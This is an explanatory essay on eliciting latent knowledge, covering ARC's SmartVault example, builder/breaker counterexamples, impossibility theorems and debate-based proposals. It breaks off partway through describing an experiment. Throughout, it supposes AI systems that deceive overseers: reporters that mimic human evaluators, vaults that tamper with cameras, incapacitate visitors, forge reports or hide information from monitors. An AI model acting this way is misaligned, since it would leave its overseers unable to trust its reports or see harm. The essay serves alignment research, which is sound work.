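# Proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge and their counterexamples

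## The problem and how proposed solutions are tested

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what their builders intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same target, describing a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable system which reports its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. Most proposed strategies come from ARC's 2021 report or from a contest in early 2022, whose outcome appears in ARC's *ELK prize results*.

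### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can be combined to stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then looks for a sequence of actions whose footage should score well.

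Many of these sequences will be far too complicated for anyone to follow. This is a problem when good footage doesn't mean a safe diamond. The footage looks just as good if the diamond on the pedestal is a fake, or if the camera no longer shows the room. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The rater sees a diamond and approves. Alexander stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI, which was trained only to get high ratings. Because the photo earns a high rating, training will push the AI towards helping such thieves, or towards faking the picture without one.

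Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras and many other independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough planner might defeat them all. For example, a person could visit the vault and write a report, but in the worst case the AI running the vault would incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. They also dislike that the owners would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

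ELK starts from the observation that the predictor already contains the missing information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera feed will still show a diamond after someone tampers with the camera, its computation must account for the tampering somewhere. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the theft worked.

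To get such answers, ARC adds a second output to the predictor. We can picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening, which produces an internal description of the situation (its latent state), and then turning this description into video. The reporter is an added model, or "head", that takes the latent state and a question as input and answers in human language. Alexander compares this setup to a chess program with two heads on one body, one rewarded when white wins and the other when black does, both drawing on everything the network has learned about chess. The reporter likewise has access to what the predictor has inferred, but whether it reports this faithfully depends on how it is trained.

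Christiano and colleagues also write the set-up down more exactly. Let *b* be the footage before the vault acts, *a* the actions, *o* the footage afterwards and *z* the latent state, a list of numbers. The predictor then consists of three learned distributions:

- *p*(*z* | *b*, *a*), a forecast of the latent state;
- *q*(*z* | *b*, *a*, *o*), a revised estimate once the later footage is in;
- *p*(*o* | *z*), which turns a latent state into footage.

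Training rewards the predictor for assigning high probability to the real footage and penalizes it for differences between the forecast and the revised estimate. The reporter computes an answer from the question and a *z* drawn from the revised estimate. People then score that answer using only *b*, *a* and *o*, without seeing *z*.

### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's baseline strategy is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. The actuators are run by an AI weak enough that people can follow everything it does from the footage and the list of actions. It may try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to anyone watching. People write down the right answers, and the reporter learns to match them. The hope is that it will stay honest later, when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues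 find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

To show how the baseline could fail, they have to assume something about how the predictor works inside. They assume a Bayes net. This is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects and, for each variable, its probabilities given its causes. A node can stand for something as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. Multiplying the probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

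P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | causes of xᵢ)

The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, infers the probabilities of the possible settings of all the other nodes, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. In this test case, the people who label the data also think with a Bayes net, but a different one. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer the likely values of their own nodes, and use the relevant nodes to answer each question.

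ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which has a function for each node in the human net that computes the node's value from some of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate node for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. The function searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human options covers that position. The reporter then uses the values of the human nodes to answer questions as a person would. If the predictor's nodes place the diamond in the robber's pack, the reporter says it is gone, even if the diamond looks safe in the video.

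Christiano and colleagues say they have no general recipe for these functions and no proof that they exist. Intuitively, they think both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to translate from the predictor's nodes to the world, and then to the human's nodes. To build a counterexample, they only need cases where the correct translation is clear.

The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes the first part of the video, the actions and the predictor's forecast of the second part, and ignores everything else in the latent state. It runs these through a copy of the human's inference to set the human nodes as a person watching that footage would, then answers from those nodes. Unlike the direct translator, which gives the answer people should believe, it gives the one they would believe after watching the footage.

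Here is how the two respond when somebody asks whether the diamond is still in the room:

| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak AI helps a thief so clumsily that people notice | No | No | No |
| People overlook a theft and label it wrongly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A strong AI hides a theft that nobody could detect | None (after training) | No | Yes |

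If people label without mistakes, the training data contains only cases like the top two rows. Both reporters match every label in those cases, so they get the same loss, the number that gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the network to reduce. The data therefore doesn't determine which reporter gradient descent finds. It might find the direct translator, and ARC has no argument that it won't. But if it finds the human simulator, the search can again do well by fooling the owners, and the reporter's answers will match what the owners wrongly believe.

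### Why ARC assumes error-free labels

When a label is wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator loses points for telling the truth. With enough of these mistakes, the two no longer tie and training favors the simulator. Some people consider this the central problem. Christiano and colleagues interpret an earlier discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as predicting that such errors would defeat the approach once AI became powerful enough.

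ARC nonetheless assumes in most of its analysis that the labels contain no errors. Even with perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator would be tied, so separating them takes something other than cleaner data. A method that favoured the direct translator with perfect labels would still favour it if the labels contained a small enough amount of error, though nobody can say how small until such a method exists.

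Christiano and colleagues do sketch ways to bring errors down:

- Penalize an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative answer. People's arbitrary habits of phrasing then stop counting against an honest reporter. This works less well for answers given as probabilities, since a forecast of 10% is rarely *unambiguously* worse than one of 90%, though scoring many individual samples from the predictor gets around that.
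- Train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken. It does no harm if the critic often leaves people unsure, provided they stay confident in enough cases to train on. A sufficiently clever critic could talk people out of any judgement at all, and the authors lean on other alignment techniques to prevent this.
- Make the reporter learn from less data. If it needs 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But the shortcuts that save data may themselves favour the simulator, for instance if the reporter can reuse the predictor's own model of how humans think.
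- Look for the few labels that have an outsized influence on the reporter, and check them again or throw them out. With a billion examples this is much cheaper than treating every one of them with extreme care.

These are only sketches, and the last one most clearly depends on solving the main problem first, because a few bad labels will stand out only if training would otherwise have produced the direct translator. Still, assuming perfect labels makes the builder's task easier, so a strategy that fails under that assumption will also fail with realistic labels.

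### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests a strategy through a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the humans might think. The builder then says what reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The baseline has already been through one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy questions, and the breaker described a case where the predictor and the humans use mismatched Bayes nets. The builder hoped training would produce the direct translator, and the breaker pointed out that it could produce the human simulator instead.

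The builder can respond to the breaker's counterexample by asking for more detail, showing that the scenario contradicts itself, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all. The breaker needs a new case if the response succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. Both sides can argue informally as long as they could fill in the details if asked, much as a mathematician skips a step when it is clear how to prove it. Christiano and colleagues fill in the details for one example, in which they replace the physical world with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and write out the predictor and the humans' concepts in code.

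Working out the details of a scenario sometimes shows that it is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recalls an objection to an alignment proposal in which an AI predicted everything by simulating physics at a very low level. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have had to be part of what it simulated. But the problem returned when he supposed only that the AI's model was lower-level than the human one, or just alien to it. The breaker also can't use some trivial counterexamples. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", would fit training data from other years, but Christiano and colleagues exclude it because they expect ordinary methods for keeping models simple to prevent it.

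A wrong answer alone doesn't win the game. The breaker has to argue three things about the model:

1. It understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases, since it then has what it needs to pin down the meaning of "diamond" or "in the room".
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question has to concern something concrete in the world, and the case has to be a central one, because the aim is to catch clear failures before worrying about borderline ones.
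3. It knows better. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

A vault meets all three if it predicts a picture of a diamond *because* it will swap the real one for a convincing fake, and then reports that the diamond is in the room. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and doesn't claim to need one yet, but it lists signs to look for. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track where the diamond is, and this tracking should be part of why the model predicts well. For the strategies known in 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little room for argument about whether the model "really" knew.

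A strategy also loses if it isn't competitive with what ARC calls an "unaligned benchmark", the same kind of system trained in the ordinary way with no attempt at honesty. A competitive strategy needs only a little more computation than this benchmark, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's own. The trained model should run about as fast and, when nobody is asking it questions, do its original job about as well. If honest systems are much more expensive, somebody will have a strong incentive to build unaligned ones instead, and the solution may go unused. This requirement rules out many ideas that would work given unlimited time, such as having people study the predictor for as long as it takes to understand it.

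### The worst-case standard

Under these rules a strategy fails as soon as one coherent case defeats it, however unlikely the case. Christiano and colleagues' main argument for this strict standard is that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. They want a method that works however large models become and whatever they learn. In *My research methodology*, Christiano argues that aiming for this may even be easier in some ways, because it takes less effort to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice, and because simple toy cases become legitimate tests. He expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the method, rather than a proof that it is safe. In the 2021 report he put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at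 perhaps 50%.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris compares worst-case thinking with cryptography. Someone designing a code assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a code that keeps messages private under that assumption will also keep them private when the eavesdropper reads fewer. If no such code exists, the designer learns that privacy has to be protected some other way.

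Some object that neither neural networks nor people think in Bayes nets. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do something like Bayesian updating or logical deduction in places, alongside much else, and that he has seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is messy. It would be odd if an honest reporter were possible for complicated minds but impossible for simple ones. I find this a persuasive answer to the objection that the test case is too simple.

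 The harder question is how much a rare case should count.

Shlegeris separates two situations that people often conflate. When an AI is searching for a plan that gets past its overseers, one weak spot is enough, because the AI is looking for one. Gradient descent does not search for ways to cause harm, so if training could produce bad models, "what matters is how common they are". The SmartVault involves both situations. Its search over actions selects for plans that exploit any gap in human judgement, but the human simulator comes out of ordinary training. A counterexample therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator in some coherent world, but not whether this happens nearly always or one time in a million.

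A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay that defends the game, argues that researchers take another speculative danger for granted in each round, until they are exploring a small, contorted part of the space of possible solutions and have discarded simple ones that might have worked. The commenter thinks researchers should respond to a counterexample by asking which training conditions would make it come true, and then running experiments. The essay itself argues that the game doesn't require a strategy to work in the worst case. A builder can argue that a strategy will *probably* work, as long as they state the assumptions that make the breaker's case improbable, and the breaker can then attack those assumptions.

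The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the strict version, though it acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. It accepts this limitation because the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly.

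## Better labels, and a proof of what labels cannot do

The baseline strategy can fail because a reporter can match every label by copying the reasoning of people who watch the footage. An obvious improvement is to get the labels from someone who knows more than a viewer does.

### A human tries to fool other humans

Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person control the vault's actuators and try to tamper with the vault in ways that other people won't notice on video. This operator then labels the footage. Because the operator chose the actions to bring about a particular outcome, they can correctly label situations that would fool someone who has to infer what happened from the video.

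Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher will make the same mistake, and the operator's label will count against it. The direct translator gets this case right as long as the predictor has detected the exploit. It also loses points when the predictor misses an exploit, but it should lose fewer than the simulated watcher.

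The breaker responds with a better human simulator. The watcher could have followed the operator's plan if the operator had explained it, because vulnerability 9 was already part of the watcher's model of the world. The watcher didn't think of it. The new reporter uses the human Bayes net but does the inference perfectly, checking the footage and actions for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities. It finds number 9 and matches the operator's label.

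Perfect inference would take far too much computation. An operator could encrypt some text, for example, and an equally clever observer might need exponential time to recover it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a bad reporter that does the best inference it can. It still makes mistakes, but they argue that the direct translator makes the same ones. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a normal room, it presumably does so by detecting the vulnerability, and a reporter with the same abilities can detect it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator cannot report it either. If this argument is right, no example in the training data favours the direct translator.

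The bad reporter and the direct translator can give different answers once a superhuman AI runs the vault. The AI might exploit a fact about transistor physics that no human understands to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The human Bayes net has no node for this, so inference within it cannot detect the tampering. The bad reporter therefore answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers that it is gone.

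A reporter that simulates the *operator* might not find these actions suspicious, even though no operator would have planned them. Christiano and colleagues argue that a human who carried out this attack would probably have stumbled on it by accident, so the reporter would be simulating an operator who is as unaware of the tampering as everyone else. They admit that an accident isn't the most likely explanation. But the reporter never saw anything so improbable in training, and assuming an accident is a plausible way for it to generalize. The most likely explanation could be even worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

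The counterexample works only if best-effort inference can match the direct translator on every question in the data without too much computation. The Alignment Research Center concedes in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of its 2022 contest, that a builder might find a trick for generating questions too hard for best-effort inference. Penalties on computation time are meant to exploit this weakness in the counterexample.

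### Simulations and hidden inputs

Training in a simulated world would give labels that don't depend on human judgement, because the builders of the simulation can look up where the diamond is. In its review of the contest entries, the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic enough simulations. A predictor trained only on poor simulations would forecast the real world worse than an ordinary system does, so it wouldn't be competitive. Adding real footage to the training solves that problem, but then the reporter might translate honestly in the simulations and do something else in the real world. Progress in machine learning could produce learned simulators that are realistic enough, but people would then have to elicit the simulator's latent knowledge, which is the original problem.

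Other contestants proposed randomly hiding parts of the input. Suppose the footage sometimes contains a clue to the theft, and the reporter can't see the part where the clue would be. A human simulator now has to work out whether the labeller saw a clue, which seems to bring it closer to working out what really happened. But a modified human simulator can make its best guess about the hidden part. Because people label only the cases they feel confident about, it can also assume that they saw enough to settle the question. Guessing can take more computation, but any predictor that works from incomplete input faces the same difficulty.

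### More sensors and experiments

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers several ways to catch an AI that tampers with its sensors. The simplest is to install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never train the AI to predict their readings. Labellers see these readings, so they notice some tampering that the main camera misses.

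Christiano worries that the reporter will learn to predict all the readings and then give the answer a person would reach from the complete set. This may take little more computation than simulating a person who sees only the main camera, especially if the AI can detect the extra sensors or guess from the owners' past behaviour where they put them. When in doubt, it can predict what a sensor would show and simulate a person looking at the result, so it doesn't have to guess exactly right.

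A commenter on the Alignment Research Center post replied that the owners control what data the AI gets. If all of it dates from before they installed the extra sensors, the AI is unlikely to account for those particular sensors. The commenter also suggested a more elaborate scheme:

1. Train a reporter that receives the extra readings, using cases where it must rely on them to answer correctly.
2. When the vault searches for a plan, feed this reporter a fixed recording in which the extra sensors pick up nothing.

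The search then gains nothing by fooling the extra sensors. But the reporter won't be able to tell the owners anything useful about what those sensors watch, so they will learn of a theft there only after the vault has carried out the plan.

A more ambitious proposal is to train a model that takes a description of *any* sensor and predicts its reading. Labellers could then consult many sensors that nobody has built. But every training example involves a real sensor, so the model may treat a description of a nonexistent one only as a false entry in the dataset, and predict whatever usually follows such entries. Even a correct prediction could be useless. An AI that seeks out and disables every sensor it can find would have disabled this one too, so the false reading is arguably what the sensor *would* have shown. Christiano also imagines an AI that covertly fills the room with tiny machines,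 which replace every object with a convincing fake. If a visitor broke an egg, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk.

The commenter thought that doctored training data could teach the model to ignore tampering. For example, after a robot arm disables a microphone, the researchers replace it with an identical one and record some footsteps. They splice the recordings together, with a warning signal at the point of tampering, and train the model to predict the result. A model that expects the microphone to stay broken will do badly. A reply in the thread said that the model could just learn to predict whatever process produced the recordings. This seems right to the extent that a spliced recording is another human-made label, which people can make only for tampering they know how to undo.

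The owners could investigate afterwards instead of adding sensors beforehand. A second AI might design an experiment to show them that something is wrong, perhaps by helping them build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. This won't work if the first AI has taken over the instruments. The owners could insist on using the same sensors and actuators that the first AI relies on, but by then it may have built others, or hidden the information it needs inside innocent-looking video.

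The second AI could also produce a false alarm by tampering with a vault that was fine. Trusting only short experiments solves this problem if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it, but it may not. Suppose an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering leaves *N* steps of work for anyone who wants to undo it. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but an attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than enough time to tamper with a clean vault from scratch. A limit short enough to rule out false alarms would therefore make the most thoroughly compromised vaults look safe.

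The last proposal assumes that an AI which hacks a camera must specify the picture it wants people to see. If it specified something physically impossible, its actions would be almost the same, but everybody would notice the tampering. The owners could therefore reject any plan that closely resembles a plan for visible tampering. Christiano's counterexample is a plan that stops working after any small change. The AI computes a hash, a short code that depends on all of its next 50,000 actions, then builds a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the code. Changing one action then prevents the tampering instead of making it visible. More realistically, an AI in a chaotic environment may have to prepare at step 17 for what it will do at step 140, so two plans with similar aims can look quite different to a person.

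Christiano claims only that these failures are possible, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The extra sensors would still be worth installing to guard a real diamond. But many of these proposals share the human operator's weakness, because they give more information to the people who make the labels, and the reporter can respond by predicting what those people will conclude. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends this to breakers as a very general strategy, which it calls "get what you train for". In the contest announcement, ARC said it suspected that better data alone would never solve ELK, and that the training loss would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

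### Training as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this suspicion in 2026. They represent training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the reward that training maximizes. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. One of their examples is an AI that judges computer code:

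- *Y* is whether the code is really correct.
- *D* is the AI's answer.
- *E* is the verdict of an evaluator, such as a human engineer.
- *U* is the reward, which is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

The truth can affect the reward only through the evaluator's verdict. Suppose an engineer labels a set of code snippets correctly, and the AI learns to match the labels. The AI might have learned to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is. Either policy would earn full reward in training, but the two would give different answers about code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect.

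Friedl and colleagues call an AI of the second kind an evaluation simulator. ARC's human simulator is the special case where the evaluator is a person.

A change of circumstances, such as the arrival of this deceptive code, is a "distributional shift", written σ. Formally, it replaces the probabilities of some variables. An agent is a function Γ that takes a shift and returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing answers based on what the agent sees. The agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts *S* if, for every σ in *S*, the policy Γ(σ) earns the highest possible expected reward. For example, an AI that reports the weather from instrument readings might learn that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If the AI is robustly capable and its reward depends on the actual weather, it will stop repeating that reading and estimate the wind from the other instruments.

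An honest answer is the value the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the question. They build on a proof by Richens and Everitt that, under certain conditions, such an agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, as long as the evaluator knows which answers are true.

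### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some shift σ in *S* and some question about *Y*,

argmax_y P_σ(*E* = *y* | what the agent sees) ≠ argmax_y P_σ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent sees).

A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of bug makes learnable mistakes, but one who occasionally presses the wrong button does not. If the training data contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. This is because the agent is rewarded for answers that match *E*, so its best policy is to give the most likely verdict, even where its own accurate model of the world points to a different answer.

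This makes the earlier worry about label errors more precise, because errors that nobody could predict needn't favour the simulator. But the theorem applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. An honest agent that loses a tiny amount of reward on a few bad labels doesn't count as robustly capable, and a real network could easily be such an agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, and that no single policy is best in all circumstances.

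In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The two best guesses agree for every σ in *S* but differ for at least one shift σ′ outside *S*. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on *S*, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two possible goals:

- *U*_truth = 1 if *D* is the most probable value of *Y* given what the agent sees, and 0 otherwise.
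- *U*_evaluator = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

Within *S*, the same policies maximize both *U*_evaluator and *U*_truth. An agent that maximizes *U*_evaluator under every shift therefore also maximizes *U*_truth within *S*, so it is robustly capable there, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Under σ′, this agent still gives the most likely verdict, even though that verdict is wrong. An honest agent would have passed the same training, so the theorem rules out only a guarantee that training will produce one.

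Human operators know their own plans, which adds an arrow into *E*. Extra sensors add arrows too. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. In their diagrams, the telescope gives Galle an additional input. Better-informed evaluators go wrong under fewer shifts, but the theorem still applies if any such shift remains. The evaluation simulator's best guess about the operator's label, given what it can see, is the same as ARC's best-effort inference.

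### What the indifference assumption contains

Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Most of Theorem 5.2 follows from assuming indifference. Once we know that the evaluation simulator earns full reward in training, indifference means that training may produce it. Christiano and colleagues had made this argument informally. The theorem states the conditions exactly and extends the argument to any evaluator, including a panel of experts with AI assistants. It gives no new reason to expect that the simulator will actually appear.

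The assumption is also stronger than it looks. An agent that is robustly capable on *S* can do anything outside *S*, so an indifferent strategy might just as well produce one that answers "banana" to every question outside its training data, like the trivial counterexample that ARC excludes. If real training were indifferent, nobody could rely on any machine-learning system to generalize. In practice these systems often generalize well, because gradient descent favours some of the models that fit the data over others. Christiano and colleagues accept that any hope of generalization depends on a regularizer or on some hypothesis about which models gradient descent tends to find. They take the human simulator more seriously than the banana reporter because it may be simpler or faster than the direct translator, and Theorem 5.2 doesn't address simplicity or speed.

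For this reason, the paper's abstract is somewhat too broad in extending the impossibility to every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Such a strategy can avoid being indifferent if gradient descent happens to favour honest agents and the developers have good grounds for believing so. The proof does establish that correct labels alone are not enough to give developers those grounds.

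The theorem doesn't cover penalties on a model's internals, for the same reason. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator behave differently outside *S*, so they are different agents, and a penalty on complexity or computation could lead training to select one over the other. A strategy with such a penalty isn't indifferent between them, but it may still select the wrong one.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question. The assumption weakens their impossibility result less than it may seem, because shared variables should make honesty easier to train, just as error-free labels do, and honesty still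 cannot be guaranteed. It would matter much more for a proof that some strategy works, because ARC worries most about cases where translating between the agent's concepts and human ones is complicated.

Finally, Theorem 5.2 requires the evaluator to make a mistake somewhere outside the training data. If the evaluator were right in every situation where the owners might ask a question, the evaluation simulator would give true answers too, and it wouldn't matter which agent the training had produced. In ARC's example, the human operator is not always right because no human understands the physics behind the attack. One possible remedy is for AI assistants to teach the operator that physics.

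## Improving human understanding before collecting labels

The builder next proposes improving people's understanding before they label anything, so that an operator could plan even the transistor attack and label the result correctly.

### AI assistants that do science

People learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science", including the parts that wouldn't be published in a journal. In a Bayes net, this means people add nodes or change the links between them, and they understand each change as they make it. They couldn't do this fast enough to keep up with a rapidly improving AI, so the proposal is to have AI assistants do most of the science and explain it to the operator.

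These assistants could themselves be misaligned. Researchers have proposed several ways to train them safely:

- In debate, two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and handing the parts to AI helpers. The next AI then learns to give the answers that the whole team reached.
- In recursive reward modelling, AIs that people have already trained help them evaluate the work of the next one.

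All of these methods break a task into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check the smallest pieces directly.

It is still unclear how well these methods work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one AI, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates by the slightly stronger Opus 4.6. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a version of debate on long reasoning tasks, and report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

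Christiano and colleagues set such doubts aside and assume that the assistants describe their results honestly and do science as well as their abilities and the available time allow. If ELK fails even under this assumption, better debates won't solve the problem. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification and concluded that the most severe ones arise even in this optimistic case.

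On these assumptions, the assistants defeat the earlier counterexample. They teach the operator about transistors, and the operator then corrupts the camera's memory and labels the footage as tampering. A reporter that does inference in the original human net answers that nothing happened, which contradicts the label.

### Gradient descent may be more efficient than science

The breaker replies that gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than people and their assistants would need. Gradient descent built the predictor's Bayes net by making whatever changes improved its forecasts, while people and their assistants make only changes that somebody can follow. There is no particular reason to think that both processes need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge.

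Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. A more powerful successor might cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Biologists might then do best by training large neural networks on biological data, knowing only that these networks predict well.

A competitive solution can use only a little more computation than the unaligned vault. Within that limit, the assistants can teach the operator a great deal, but perhaps not everything the predictor has learned. The breaker's new reporter does its best inference in the best human-understandable Bayes net that can be reached with that much computation. As far as the operator and assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. If the vault later tampers with the camera by exploiting something outside that net, the reporter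 will say the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. A builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Until someone does, the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could have learned about some feature of the world by doing X, and the builder has to find a contradiction in those answers.

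Many entries in the 2022 contest used AI assistance or debates to improve the labels. The Alignment Research Center generally replied that by "human simulator" it already means a model that simulates the limit of a long process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another. This stronger simulator might be too slow or complex to beat the direct translator, or might even be right about everything, but an entrant would need a new argument to show either.

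Some readers had expected a more damaging objection. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022), where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, points out that the objection concerns only the amount of computation required, which hardly matters to someone guarding a diamond. In the essay's story, a man admits to friends that his bargain SmartVault held a photo in front of the camera while the diamond disappeared. The friends had paid five times as much for a vault based on debate. According to the essay, a sensible designer would give the reporter enough computation to keep up with the vault, or let AIs debate the vault's actions before a human judge instead of letting a black box choose them.

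The essay is right about what ARC has shown. The counterexample doesn't establish that debate would mislead the owner, and it gives no estimate of the extra cost. An honest vault at five times the price would fail ARC's test, but many owners would still buy it. Almost nobody would buy one at ten thousand times the price. The essay acknowledges that competitiveness could matter a lot when companies race to build powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues would still push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as they could if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, because well-taught labellers with deliberately tricky examples have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

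### Extrapolating to better evaluators

People may not need to reach full understanding themselves if the reporter can learn how their judgements change as they study a case more carefully. Suppose that evaluator *H*(1) studies each case for an hour, *H*(2) for a day, *H*(3) for a month with AI help, and so on. If the judgements become correct for large enough *n*, we could train a model on *H*(1) to *H*(*N*) and hope that it generalizes to the truth, or at least to the judgements of some extremely careful *H*(*K*). Several contestants proposed versions of this.

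The Alignment Research Center answers that the model could learn *H*(*M*) for some *M* a little larger than *N*. *H*(*M*) is a better evaluator than any that labelled the training data, so it can match every label they got right, but it can still miss some kinds of tampering. If simulating *H*(*M*) is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, training does not favour the direct translator.

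The builder can prevent this by tagging each label with its *n* and keeping the mistaken labels. *H*(1) overlooks things that *H*(*M*) would notice, so a model that always gives *H*(*M*)'s answers would be penalized on the examples tagged "1". The model has to learn how the answers change with *n*, and the owners can then ask it for the answers at a very large *n*.

But the simplest way to do well on every tag may be to model the process that produced the labels. Such a model treats the tag as evidence of how the label was made. If the owners enter *n* = 1,000,000, a tag that the process could never have produced, the likeliest explanation might be an accident such as a typing error, in which case the model would predict an ordinary evaluator's answer. The reporter that simulated the human operator had the same problem, since it treated the superhuman attack as something the operator had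 stumbled on.

### Training on descriptions of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., August 2026) tests a related idea on language models and presents it partly as an approach to ELK. The researchers add a short description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When they use the trained model, they instead describe a better evaluator than any in the training data.

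Harris and colleagues' first experiment was about political bias. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same kind of text from a progressive and a conservative stance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, giving stronger responses to prompts on the profile's own side. The researchers used most of these to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, once with the correct profile in each prompt, once with no profile, and once with the profiles shuffled at random. They included the shuffled version to check whether extra text in the prompt was enough to produce the effect. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs. In these tests, they told the model trained with correct profiles that its evaluator was unbiased, which no training prompt had said.

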